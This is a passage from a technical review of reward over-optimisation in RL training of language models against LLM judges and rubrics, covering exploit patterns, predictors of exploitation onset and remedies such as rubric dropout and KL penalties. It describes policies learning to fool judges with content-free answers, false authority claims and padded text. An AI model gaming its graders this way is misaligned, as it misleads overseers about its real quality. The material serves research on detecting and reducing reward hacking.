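Gao and colleagues measured this growth directly. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence in their reinforcement learning runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d was roughly proportional to steps. This supports the assumption behind the 57% prediction. But with a larger penalty, KL divergence levelled off. A gold score plotted against steps then levels off too, even if it would have kept falling if the policy had moved further.

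Mahmoud and colleagues used a penalty with a weight of 0.01. If it slowed the policy late in training, that could explain why quality declined so gently after step 250, but not why it rose slowly before the peak. The learning rate increased gradually over roughly the first 24 steps, which explains some of the slow rise, but not why the score had reached only 51% of its peak gain by step 100.

KL divergence may have grown more slowly with training steps in Wang's runs than Gao and colleagues found, even though Wang's runs had no KL penalty. The larger policy took about 2.6 times as many steps to start fooling the Qwen 7B judge as the smaller policy took with the Qwen 3B judge. Its KL divergence at that point was about 2.3 times as high, whereas quadratic growth would have made it 6.6 times as high. This is weak evidence because the comparison involves different policies and judges and only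 a few runs, but it is a reason not to assume that GRPO behaves like Gao and colleagues' 2022 runs.

Policy size also complicates comparisons by step. In the 2022 experiments, the 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL divergence than the smaller one after the same number of steps, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy would therefore have peaked later on a plot against steps. The same effect might explain why the panel's score for Mahmoud and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter policy was still at its highest at step 400, whereas the score for the 7-billion-parameter policy had peaked by step 250. The larger policy may also have been harder to over-optimise, and we can't tell which explanation is right without KL measurements.

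Rubric training also makes answers longer, which directly affects KL divergence because an answer's KL divergence is the sum of the contributions from its tokens. In the medical run with the weak judge, answers became 4.1 times as long. Even if the average contribution per token had stayed constant, that growth would have quadrupled the KL divergence and doubled d.

The choice of axis can change a qualitative conclusion. When Wang compared the two policies against the Qwen 7B judge, the larger policy reached the lower fooling threshold slightly sooner than the smaller one when measured in steps and slightly later when measured in KL divergence. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, but in a study with more runs, the two axes could support conflicting conclusions.

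An alternative to plotting the gold score against KL divergence is to plot it against the proxy score, which every training run records. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike this way, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. This axis is less useful with rubrics because the proxy score is capped. In Yang and colleagues' medical run with the largest policy, the reward on training prompts averaged 98.0% over steps 400 to 600, so the late decline in quality would have fallen within the last few points of the axis.

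### What a biased gold judge can and cannot do

A fit also depends on how the gold score on the vertical axis is measured. In the rubric experiments, another language model usually assigns that score. As Yang and colleagues argue, a constant bias in that model's scores shifts the curve up or down without changing its shape.

The argument extends to judges with fixed error rates. Suppose a gold judge accepts a share τ of the criteria that an answer truly meets and a share f of those it doesn't. If the answers truly meet a share q of the criteria, and all criteria have equal weight, the judge's score is

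f + (τ − f)q.

With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a policy whose true quality is 30% at the start, 50% at the peak and 40% at the end gets judge scores of 34%, 50% and 42%. The judge understates the changes, but the policy loses half of its gain on either measure. Dividing each gain by the peak gain cancels τ and f, so this kind of bias does not affect the normalised formulas.

They aren't immune when τ and f change during training. Even if a judge's rule stays the same, its average error can change because the policy's answers change. Suppose a judge deducts one point for every 1,000 characters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the weighted sum lengthened answers from 3,000 to 11,700 characters, so this judge's score would fall by 8.7 points even if the substance were just as good. A judge that favours length could instead hide a real decline.

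Such errors probably don't explain all of Yang and colleagues' science result. To produce the whole fall from 67.5% to 46%, the gold judge, Claude Sonnet, would have had to start wrongly rejecting about a third of what it had accepted at the peak. But much smaller changes matter when fitting a formula. In the medical run, a drift of 1 or 2 points would be a large part of the 3-point decline and would noticeably change the estimate of β.

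### How well do gold judges agree?

On the untrained policy's answers, each member of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with the majority of the other two, or with their shared verdict, on 95–97% of criteria. Agreement with human experts was lower. Requiring a unanimous verdict gave a macro-F1 of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, though one can't subtract these figures from the 95–97% because they use a different measure and different answers. The unanimous verdict scored about the same as the individual judges and no better than the best of them, which suggests that the judges often make the same mistakes. Inconsistent expert labels could also limit the scores, as experts disagree with one another to a similar degree.

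Judges can disagree sharply when they have no rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared answers from the untrained model with answers from policies trained on the weighted sum. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model, averaged over three training runs.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
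| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, one judge's preferences imply that training improved nearly every answer, while the other's imply that it made nearly every answer worse. A curve based on either judge's preferences would look convincing on its own. No constant correction reconciles the two, because their preference rates differ by 89 points in science, 28 in medicine and 1 in writing. The judges may weigh added detail against conciseness differently, but the preference rates don't show which judge is closer to what scientists would want.

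The ratings agree more for Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy trained with the strong judge. All three frontier models rated its answers worse overall than the untrained model's when they saw no rubric. On the scale from 1 to 7, however, Gemini 3 Pro's rating fell by 1.39 and Claude Opus 4.6's by only 0.74. This is good evidence about the direction of the change, but the estimates of its size differ by a factor of nearly two, which is too much to test a formula that has to predict that size.

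Agreement would also be poor evidence if the policy had learned in training to fool several judges at once, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train one starting policy against rubric judges of at least four sizes from the same model family, with the prompts and rubrics held fixed. Parallel runs would use generative verifiers on mathematics problems with known answers. Preference reward models trained for the same policy would serve as a control, since the formula should hold for them. If it failed for them too, the cause could be GRPO or the newer policy rather than the type of grader.

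The main runs would have no KL penalty, so that KL divergence doesn't level off before the peak. At each checkpoint, the researchers would sample answers from the current policy and compare their probabilities under the current and starting policies to calculate KL divergence per answer and per token. Wang measured it per answer every 5 to 10 steps in most runs. Spacing the checkpoints evenly by d would prevent a period of rapid change from falling between two measurements.

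Continuing runs further past the peak helps distinguish the two formulas more than measuring more often does. Suppose accuracy is near 60% and the peak gain is 10 points. At 1.5 times the peak distance, the formulas differ by 1.4 points, and a test would need about 19,000 problems to make that difference four standard errors. At twice the peak distance, where KL divergence is four times its value at the peak, they differ by 6.1 points, and about 1,000 problems would be enough. Real experiments would need more problems, because this calculation ignores uncertainty about the peak itself.

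Known answers can supply the gold score for mathematics. For rubric tasks, human experts would have to mark answers from the start of training, from around the peak and from well beyond it, without knowing which checkpoint produced them. A language-model judge could score 1,000 answers per checkpoint while the experts mark a random 100 of them. The judge's average over all 1,000 could then be corrected by adding the average amount by which the experts' marks exceed the judge's on those 100. If this correction stays the same throughout training, the judge's bias is fixed. Any change in it measures drift in the judge's bias that could otherwise be mistaken for over-optimisation. The experts should also judge overall quality without the rubric, because the rubric may omit what matters most.

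Each combination of policy and judge needs several runs. Four of Wang's runs trained the larger policy against the Qwen 7B judge with identical settings. Three passed the higher fooling threshold at steps 51, 88 and 90, and the fourth had not passed it by step 150. If gold scores peak at similarly scattered points, the average curve will have a broader, lower peak than any single run, and a formula fitted to it will not describe any individual run. Researchers should therefore fit each run separately and compare the coefficients.

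Researchers would choose the rival formulas before training, including one that levels off instead of falling, and fit each to the measurements up to just past the peak. They would accept the formula that best predicts the remaining measurements, provided its errors are no larger than the differences between repeated runs. To test whether judge size predicts the coefficients α and β, they would leave out one size, estimate its coefficients from the trend across the others, and compare the predicted curve with the measured one.

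## Can exploitation be predicted before training starts?

A developer can partly predict exploitation. In experiments with one small policy, two measurements made before training predicted which of a judge's known flaws the policy would exploit first, and roughly when. Nobody has yet used such measurements to predict how high the gold score will rise or where it will peak, as the third claim in an over-optimisation law requires.

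### Exposure

Some judges accept answers with almost no content, such as stray symbols or bare assertions of correctness. A developer can test a judge on a list of such patterns, but a policy can only learn a pattern that it sometimes writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore measure two things for each pattern. Its propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of the pattern. Its false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. With N answers per training step,

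exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate.

This is the expected number of answers per step that the pattern gets past the judge at the start of training. N was 256 in these experiments.

In measurements of one policy, 1.87% of answers imitate an official notice, and the judge accepts 30% of these imitations. The exposure is 256 × 0.0187 × 0.30, or about 1.4. The same policy makes an unsupported claim of correctness in 1.40% of its answers, but the judge accepts 90% of them, so this rarer pattern has an exposure of about 3.2, more than twice as high. The table compares these values with those for another policy and the same judge.

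| Starting policy | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Imitation notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |
| First | Unsupported claim of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| Second | False claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Second | Unsupported claim of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

With the second policy, the more common pattern has the higher exposure, although the judge accepts it less often. In both cases, the pattern with the higher exposure spread first during training.

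### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Unlike Wang's judges, these judges saw the reference answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it.

On its own, this policy hardly ever writes the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fell into any of the 14 families that Lyu and colleagues studied, and exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted all 19. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of the answers with patterns. They made three versions of the policy, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern is the same whichever version it marks, so this design changes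 propensity while holding the judge fixed.

The seven judges had between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters. Lyu and colleagues used four for the core runs and held out the other three to test whether the results carried over. On the policy's ordinary answers, the six judges they checked were 93% to 99% accurate, with right and wrong answers given equal weight.

| Runs | Judges | Prompts | Number of runs | Runs with exploitation |
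|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4 | Hard | 12 | 7 |
| Core | 4 | Easy | 12 | 0 |
| Held-out judges | 3 | Hard | 9 | 5 |
| Nothing planted | 1 of the core judges | Hard | 3 | 0 |

Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps. Every ten steps, the policy answered test problems, and Lyu and colleagues counted the wrong answers that showed a pattern and passed the judge. Exploitation began when one pattern's share of all test answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there at the next check.

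### The first pattern exploited

In all 12 runs with exploitation, the first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of them and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs it had the highest value on neither measure, but the product of the two was still the largest.

The false-positive rate alone was a useful predictor. For a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the core runs, the exploited pattern has the higher exposure 97.4% of the time and the higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. Exposure's main advantage is in predicting which of several patterns that the judge often accepts will be exploited first.

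A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One core judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard prompts and exploited the original in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge much more likely to accept two of the patterns. It accepted them on more than 60% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

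Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. Six used policies with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In all six, the pattern with the higher exposure took hold first, even though it had either a lower propensity or a lower false-positive rate than the other. Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose clear cases, training only policies in which one pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times any other's.

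In the other four runs, they repeated an earlier run but made the reward reject one pattern automatically. Exposure gave the right prediction in three of them, and the false-positive rate gave it in none. In two of these runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. Blocking the pattern a judge accepts most often can therefore leave the outcome unchanged if the policy rarely produces it. Blocking the pattern that had spread first in the earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, until another one spread.

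### When exploitation begins

Suppose a pattern takes hold once it has earned a fixed number of rewards, C. If it earns E rewards per step, this takes C/E steps, so doubling the exposure halves the wait. On a plot of the logarithm of the step against the logarithm of exposure, the points would lie on a line with a slope of −1. For the first pattern in each of the 12 runs, Lyu and colleagues fitted

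ln(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure),

which is close to 281 divided by the exposure. For the unsupported claim in the first policy above, the formula gives step 84, with a 90% range from 45 to 158. Exploitation actually began at step 60.

In all six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation took hold within the predicted range but early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The number of rewards a pattern needs to take hold isn't really fixed either. It ranged from 234 to 804 across the main runs, and patterns earned rewards faster as training made the patterns more common.

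No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, but 1.92 isn't a safe threshold. The formula predicts that a pattern with an exposure of 1 would take hold at about step 281, near the end of these runs, so one might take hold in a longer run. At the natural exposure of at most 0.03, the formula predicts that this would take more than 10,000 steps, but no one has tested the formula anywhere near that range.

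### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues had the untrained policy attempt every problem eight times. They called a problem hard if the policy solved it once or twice, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. The core runs form 12 pairs, and the two runs in each pair differ only in whether the prompts are hard or easy. In 7 pairs, the policy exploited the judge only in the run with hard prompts, and no pair showed exploitation only in the run with easy prompts. Some patterns didn't spread on easy prompts despite exposures as high as 9.4.

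GRPO's group normalisation helps explain this. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group. Accepted answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the mean is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). After normalisation, each accepted answer has the value

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

If the judge accepts only one answer in the group, that answer has a value of 2.5. If it accepts six, each has a value of 0.5. Early in training, the exploited judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard prompts and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted pattern counted about 2.6 times as much on hard prompts.

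The policy's honest answers also compete with the pattern. GRPO discourages rejected answers, so a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. With false-positive rate f, the average value of the pattern is roughly

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this value is +0.98 when q is 0.21 but −0.06 when q is 0.64. On easy prompts, solving the problem gets about as much reward as cheating. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this value by propensity, and the resulting score separated exploited from unexploited patterns in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

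Dividing by the standard deviation is only part of the cause, because an accepted answer would still count more than twice as much on hard prompts if GRPO only subtracted the mean. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the entire difference.

### Later takeovers and other limits

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what happens after the first pattern spreads. Once that pattern fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rises to the pattern's rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. In three of the runs with two planted patterns, the second had replaced the first by step 300, even though the second pattern's initial exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46.

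The evidence also comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy and from patterns that Lyu and colleagues already knew and had planted. In the main runs, the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. No exploitation occurred without planting, so the study doesn't show that exposure can predict flaws that a policy discovers on its own.

A developer must also be able to list the patterns and count them. This is practical for content-free answers, but most of the wrong answers that Wang's judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. A developer can estimate how many such answers a judge will accept without knowing which kind of mistake will spread. When accepted errors are already common, their exact starting rate may matter little. Moya and colleagues ran GRPO from two fine-tuned policies, which gave wrong but accepted answers 39% and 49% of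 the time. After 20 rounds, accuracy had fallen from about 31% to 2.2% in one and 0.5% in the other.

For rubrics, the nearest evidence comes from the CHERRL environment of Wang and colleagues. Its reward always includes the bonus for the planted feature, so exposure would depend only on how often the policy produces that feature. Exposure would not account for the feature's link with good answers, which was associated with an earlier start to hacking. The odds ratio for that link is calculated from the first steps of training, so it can serve as an early warning but not as a prediction made before training starts.

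### A blind test of how far judges are fooled

Wang tried to predict the plateau, the fooled fraction late in training. Wang compared eight new predictors with three simpler ones, including AUC, across eight combinations of policy and judge. Using a rule written in advance, Wang selected the calibration slope, which measures how steeply the chance that an answer is correct rises with the judge's raw score. Its rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC.

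Wang then froze the prediction formulas and trained the smaller policy against three new judges, with four runs each. The calibration slope ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ranked all three correctly. The average error in the predicted plateau was 0.188 for the calibration slope and 0.095 for AUC.

Wang calls the test inconclusive. A random predictor would rank three judges correctly one time in six, so AUC's success is weak evidence too. Choosing the best of several predictors on only eight cases probably made the calibration slope look better than it was. The test does show why a strong correlation on known judges is not enough to trust a predictor on new ones.

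### Forecasting from the whole training recipe

The outcome depends on the training setup as well as on the judge and the starting policy. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a policy that hacked more before training could take longer to reach widespread hacking than one that had hacked less. The learning rate, the prompt order and the number of answers per prompt all changed the timing.

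The method simulates a training run. For each prompt, the simulator stores the probabilities that the policy will answer correctly, hack or do something else. It draws a batch of simulated answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using rules learned from real runs. Under these rules, a hack on one prompt can make hacks on other prompts more likely. Repeating the simulation gives a range of estimates for the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks.

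The tasks were programming problems in which a policy could earn full reward by supplying its own weak test. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then made forecasts for eight unseen recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model and checked them by training that model 10 times with each recipe.

| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
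|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the recipe itself | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one recipe, probably because hacking never became widespread. In such cases, Deng and colleagues recorded the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulation's average error rises to 12.9%, still less than half the error from the five real runs (26.9%).

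Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four prompt orders that seemed likely to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. It tended to start earlier when easy problems came first. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. This explanation fits Lyu and colleagues' results on hard prompts.

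The 10 reference runs took about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model, so the method saves computing time only when a developer wants to compare several recipes. All the experiments used the same loophole and pool of prompts. Programs could identify hacks by running tests on each answer, but most rubric tasks have no equally reliable way to label hacks. It is unknown whether the method works with language-model judges.

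### Signs inside the policy

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs that a policy is about to start hacking. They measured the policy's ability to judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether the grader will accept it, and work out how to exploit the difference. They call this ability PRIME. Because they measured it at checkpoints during training, a developer can use it to spot the risk of hacking in a run in progress, but not to compare judges beforehand.

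The main policy had 14 billion parameters and wrote programs for an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. A complete set of tests supplied the gold score. At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues asked the policy about a fixed collection of programs, and two other language models graded its replies. The three abilities passed a set threshold at steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, in which at least a quarter of new answers were hacks, began at step 164. Probes of the policy's internal activations detected each ability a few steps before the questions did.

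A combined score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The score also provided information that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, those with high scores averaged 37% hacks twenty steps later, and those with low scores averaged 5%. The 0.35 threshold applies only to these runs, and the three loopholes were known in advance, so a developer would have to recalibrate the score for another task.

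### Onset and the quality peak

A rule for onset gives the time at which a particular kind of exploitation becomes common. The gold score peaks when the losses from exploitation begin to outweigh the policy's real improvement, which can be a different time. Let e be the share of answers that exploit the judge, all of them wrong, and let A be the accuracy of the rest. Overall accuracy is then (1 − e) × A, and it peaks when

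(rate of increase of A) / A = (rate of increase of e) / (1 − e).

Suppose 5% of answers exploit the reward, and the other answers are 50% accurate and improving by 0.2 percentage points per step. Overall accuracy keeps rising until exploitation grows by more than 0.38 points per step. Exposure helps estimate when exploitation will reach 5%, but not how fast it will grow afterwards or how much the policy can still learn. Both are needed to predict when accuracy will peak and how high. If the policy isn't learning, accuracy falls as soon as exploitation grows, so there is no later peak to predict.

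Published runs confirm that exploitation can begin before or after true performance peaks. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, the share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. This peak came about 60 steps before sustained hacking, and also before the combined PRIME score passed 0.35. By then, programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones had already become more common, though they didn't count as hacks. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, by contrast, the judge was already being fooled more often before the accuracy of the sampled training answers peaked.

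Gao and colleagues could estimate the peak gold score from the size of the reward model, partly because policy size made little difference in their experiments. Exposure depends on the policy as much as on the judge, so a law that predicted the peak gold score from exposure would need new measurements for every starting policy, even with the same judge.

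## Which changes to the reward reduce the damage?

The most direct remedy is a more accurate judge or a more specific rubric, but a developer can also change how it turns verdicts into a reward. Of the changes below, debate between two copies of the policy has the best evidence for raising the peak. Leaving out criteria at random slows the decline after the peak but hardly affects the peak itself. No single change deals with wrong verdicts, missing criteria and faulty aggregation together.

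### Leaving out part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout, the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, borrows an idea from neural networks, where dropout switches off random units so that the network can't rely on any one of them. At each training step, the method removes a random fraction f of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three. The reward is the weighted average over the rest:

reward = (sum of wₖcₖ over kept criteria) / (sum of wₖ over kept criteria).

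With this method, a stock phrase that satisfies "well-organized" earns credit only at steps where that criterion counts toward the reward. The judge still scores the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls and the developer can record the full score.

All answers to one prompt share the same mask, the list of criteria kept at that step, so identical answers get the same score. With separate masks, two identical answers that meet criterion A but not criterion B could score 1 and 0, if the reward counted only A for the first and only B for the second. GRPO would then reinforce one and discourage the other.

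A short calculation suggests why dropout might help. Let δₖ be an answer's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict. With the full rubric, the answer's lead over the group is the sum of wₖδₖ, before any division by total weight or standard deviation. If each criterion stays with probability 1 − f, independently of the others, the lead has

mean = (1 − f) × (sum of wₖδₖ), and

variance = f(1 − f) × (sum of wₖ²δₖ²).

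The mean shrinks by the same factor for every answer, and GRPO removes that factor when it divides by the standard deviation, so the only remaining effect is noise. Suppose two answers each lead by 10, one through a single criterion with weight 10 and the other through ten criteria with weight 1 (taking each δ as 1). With f = 0.5, both have a mean lead of 5, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and 1.6 for the second. Training therefore pushes less steadily towards a gain on one criterion than towards a broad improvement.

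Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The noise also affects a real improvement on one vital criterion, such as telling a parent to have a baby examined. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could exempt such criteria from dropout, but they did not test this.

### Why near-duplicates must go together

Long rubrics often have two criteria that reward the same behaviour. If dropout removes each one independently 50% of the time, both are gone at only 25% of steps, and at least one still rewards the behaviour at the other 75%. With r such criteria, each removed with probability f, the chance of removing all of them is fʳ.

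Block Dropout groups similar criteria before training and then keeps or removes each group as a whole, so a repeated requirement disappears about half the time. Yang and colleagues turned each criterion into a vector with a text-embedding model and linked pairs whose cosine similarity was at least 0.62. One rubric in the paper concerns nursemaid's elbow, an early childhood injury. Two of its criteria require the response to state that the injury is very rare after age seven, one of them under a set heading, and the method correctly grouped them. But it put two criteria about the peak age of two to three years in different groups, so it misses some duplicates.

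Ordinary dropout is much less effective when criteria are duplicated or otherwise correlated. On saved science answers, dropping 50% of the criteria independently removed only about 20% of the variation in reward. Yang and colleagues estimate that dropping whole blocks removes about 30%.

### How much dropout helped

The table gives gold scores for the same policies and tests as the earlier runs without dropout. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600, and "dropout" means ordinary dropout.

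| Policy | Test | Peak, no dropout | Peak, 50% dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B | Medical | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B | Medical | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B | Science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
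| 1.7B | Science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised late scores by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA, but barely changed the peaks. It reduced the decline without eliminating it. On science, the largest policy lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600 with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. The gap between runs with and without dropout persisted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data.

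The evidence for the medical gains is weak. The 3-point gain comes from the 4B run with 50% dropout, which had a late score of 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. The science gains are better evidence because they are larger and appear at all three sizes, although each comes from a single run.

Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report. The largest difference uses the low 4B medical run. In an earlier pair of runs with the same settings, Block Dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout, 25.1 to 26.2.

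In the medical runs with the largest policy, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria gave late scores above the baseline, while dropping 60% gave a score half a point below it. At 60%, the remaining criteria may have covered too little of what makes an answer good. Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, which does roughly the opposite by giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. Its late score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the unmodified reward, but they ran a simplified version, and only once.

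Rubric Dropout adds almost no overhead, and Block Dropout adds only the step of grouping criteria before training. Both make it harder for the policy to keep gaining reward from the same wrong verdict. They don't correct the verdict or add missing criteria, and the reward is still a weighted sum.

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, leave out criteria by topic instead of at random. They sort HealthBench's criteria into five classes, such as accuracy and completeness, and train on one class at a time. This changes the aggregation, because extra completeness can't make up for inaccuracy while only accuracy is rewarded. Over five runs at each of four model sizes, scores on unseen HealthBench prompts were 0.011 to 0.026 higher than with a weighted sum of all the criteria. The method requires sorting the criteria and choosing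 an order for the classes, and the order affected the results. These scores come from the same kind of rubric that supplied the reward, so they don't show whether the method reduces over-optimisation.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit errors in the grader, but it doesn't correct those errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested three penalty weights with an ordinary weighted sum and with ProRubric, its method of judging criteria in groups. Each figure for a trained model is an average over three runs.

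| Reward | KL weight | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum | 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| Weighted sum | 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum | 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric | 0 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric | 0.005 | 36.9 | 30.2 | 9,100 |
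| ProRubric | 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric | 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

With the weighted sum, appropriateness recovered only when learning had nearly stopped: at a penalty weight of 0.04, coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's. Smaller penalties removed most of the gain in coverage and left the answers as long and inappropriate as before. Appropriateness fell from the start in this setting, so it had no peak that a penalty could shift.

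The results with ProRubric are less bleak than what *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes about penalties. At a penalty weight of 0.01, the policy kept 3.9 of its 8.4 points of added coverage, and its appropriateness was 48.0 instead of 36.8. A moderate penalty can therefore be a reasonable compromise if the aggregation is sound, but the developer has to find the right weight by measuring quality.

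In mathematics, a KL penalty worked better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a policy on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. Without a penalty, accuracy peaked early while the judge's score rose sharply, and the policy filled its answers with brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, as did gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients in training. Final accuracy was higher with gradient regularisation than with the KL penalty.

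The kind of exploit may explain the difference. Strings of HTML tags are very improbable under the starting policy, so a KL penalty strongly discourages them. Padded medical advice consists of ordinary sentences that the starting policy might well have written. But KL penalties also failed to prevent the fall in Liu and colleagues' experiments with judges that scored without reasoning, so developers can't assume that such penalties will work outside medicine.

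### Several judges or several votes

Researchers first combined graders to reduce over-optimisation of preference reward models. Coste and colleagues found that cautious combinations, such as taking the lowest score from several models, achieved this. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the models share some errors.

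The same limit applies to prompted judges. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the error in the average of k judges has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance by 40%, and adding more judges can't reduce it by more than half. Training makes this worse by reinforcing the answers on which the judges make the same mistake.

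Asking the same judge repeatedly gives the least protection, because the votes share all of that judge's systematic errors. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes for every reward in their baseline runs, and the policy still learned to exploit the judge.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether majority voting makes LLM judges less likely to accept answers with almost no content. They used ten such answers, including a colon and the words "Thought process:". The judges also received a reference answer and should have rejected all ten. Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The test changed the reasoning and the number of votes together, so the effect of voting alone is unclear.

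The judges in a panel may share fewer errors if they come from different model families. But in Zhou's experiment, a policy trained on its own verdicts also became better at fooling Gemma, a model from another family, so a mixed panel would not remove the problem. Kenton and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all trained each policy against a single judge, so we can't tell from their results whether a panel would raise the peak or slow the fall. A panel of k judges also costs roughly k times as much to run. It can reduce wrong verdicts but can't supply missing criteria.

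### Updating the rubric during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) addresses missing criteria by adding new ones as the policy changes. One of its examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an unnecessary fact about solubility in acid gets full marks, and so does one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The rubric's writer could hardly have foreseen every such addition.

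At each step, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, either the starting policy or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini examines each pair for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the prompt's human-written rubric before calculating the reward.

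A proposition in the paper motivates this. It assumes that true quality is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria and that the judge's verdicts are correct. The difference between the update from the incomplete rubric and the update from the complete one is then at most

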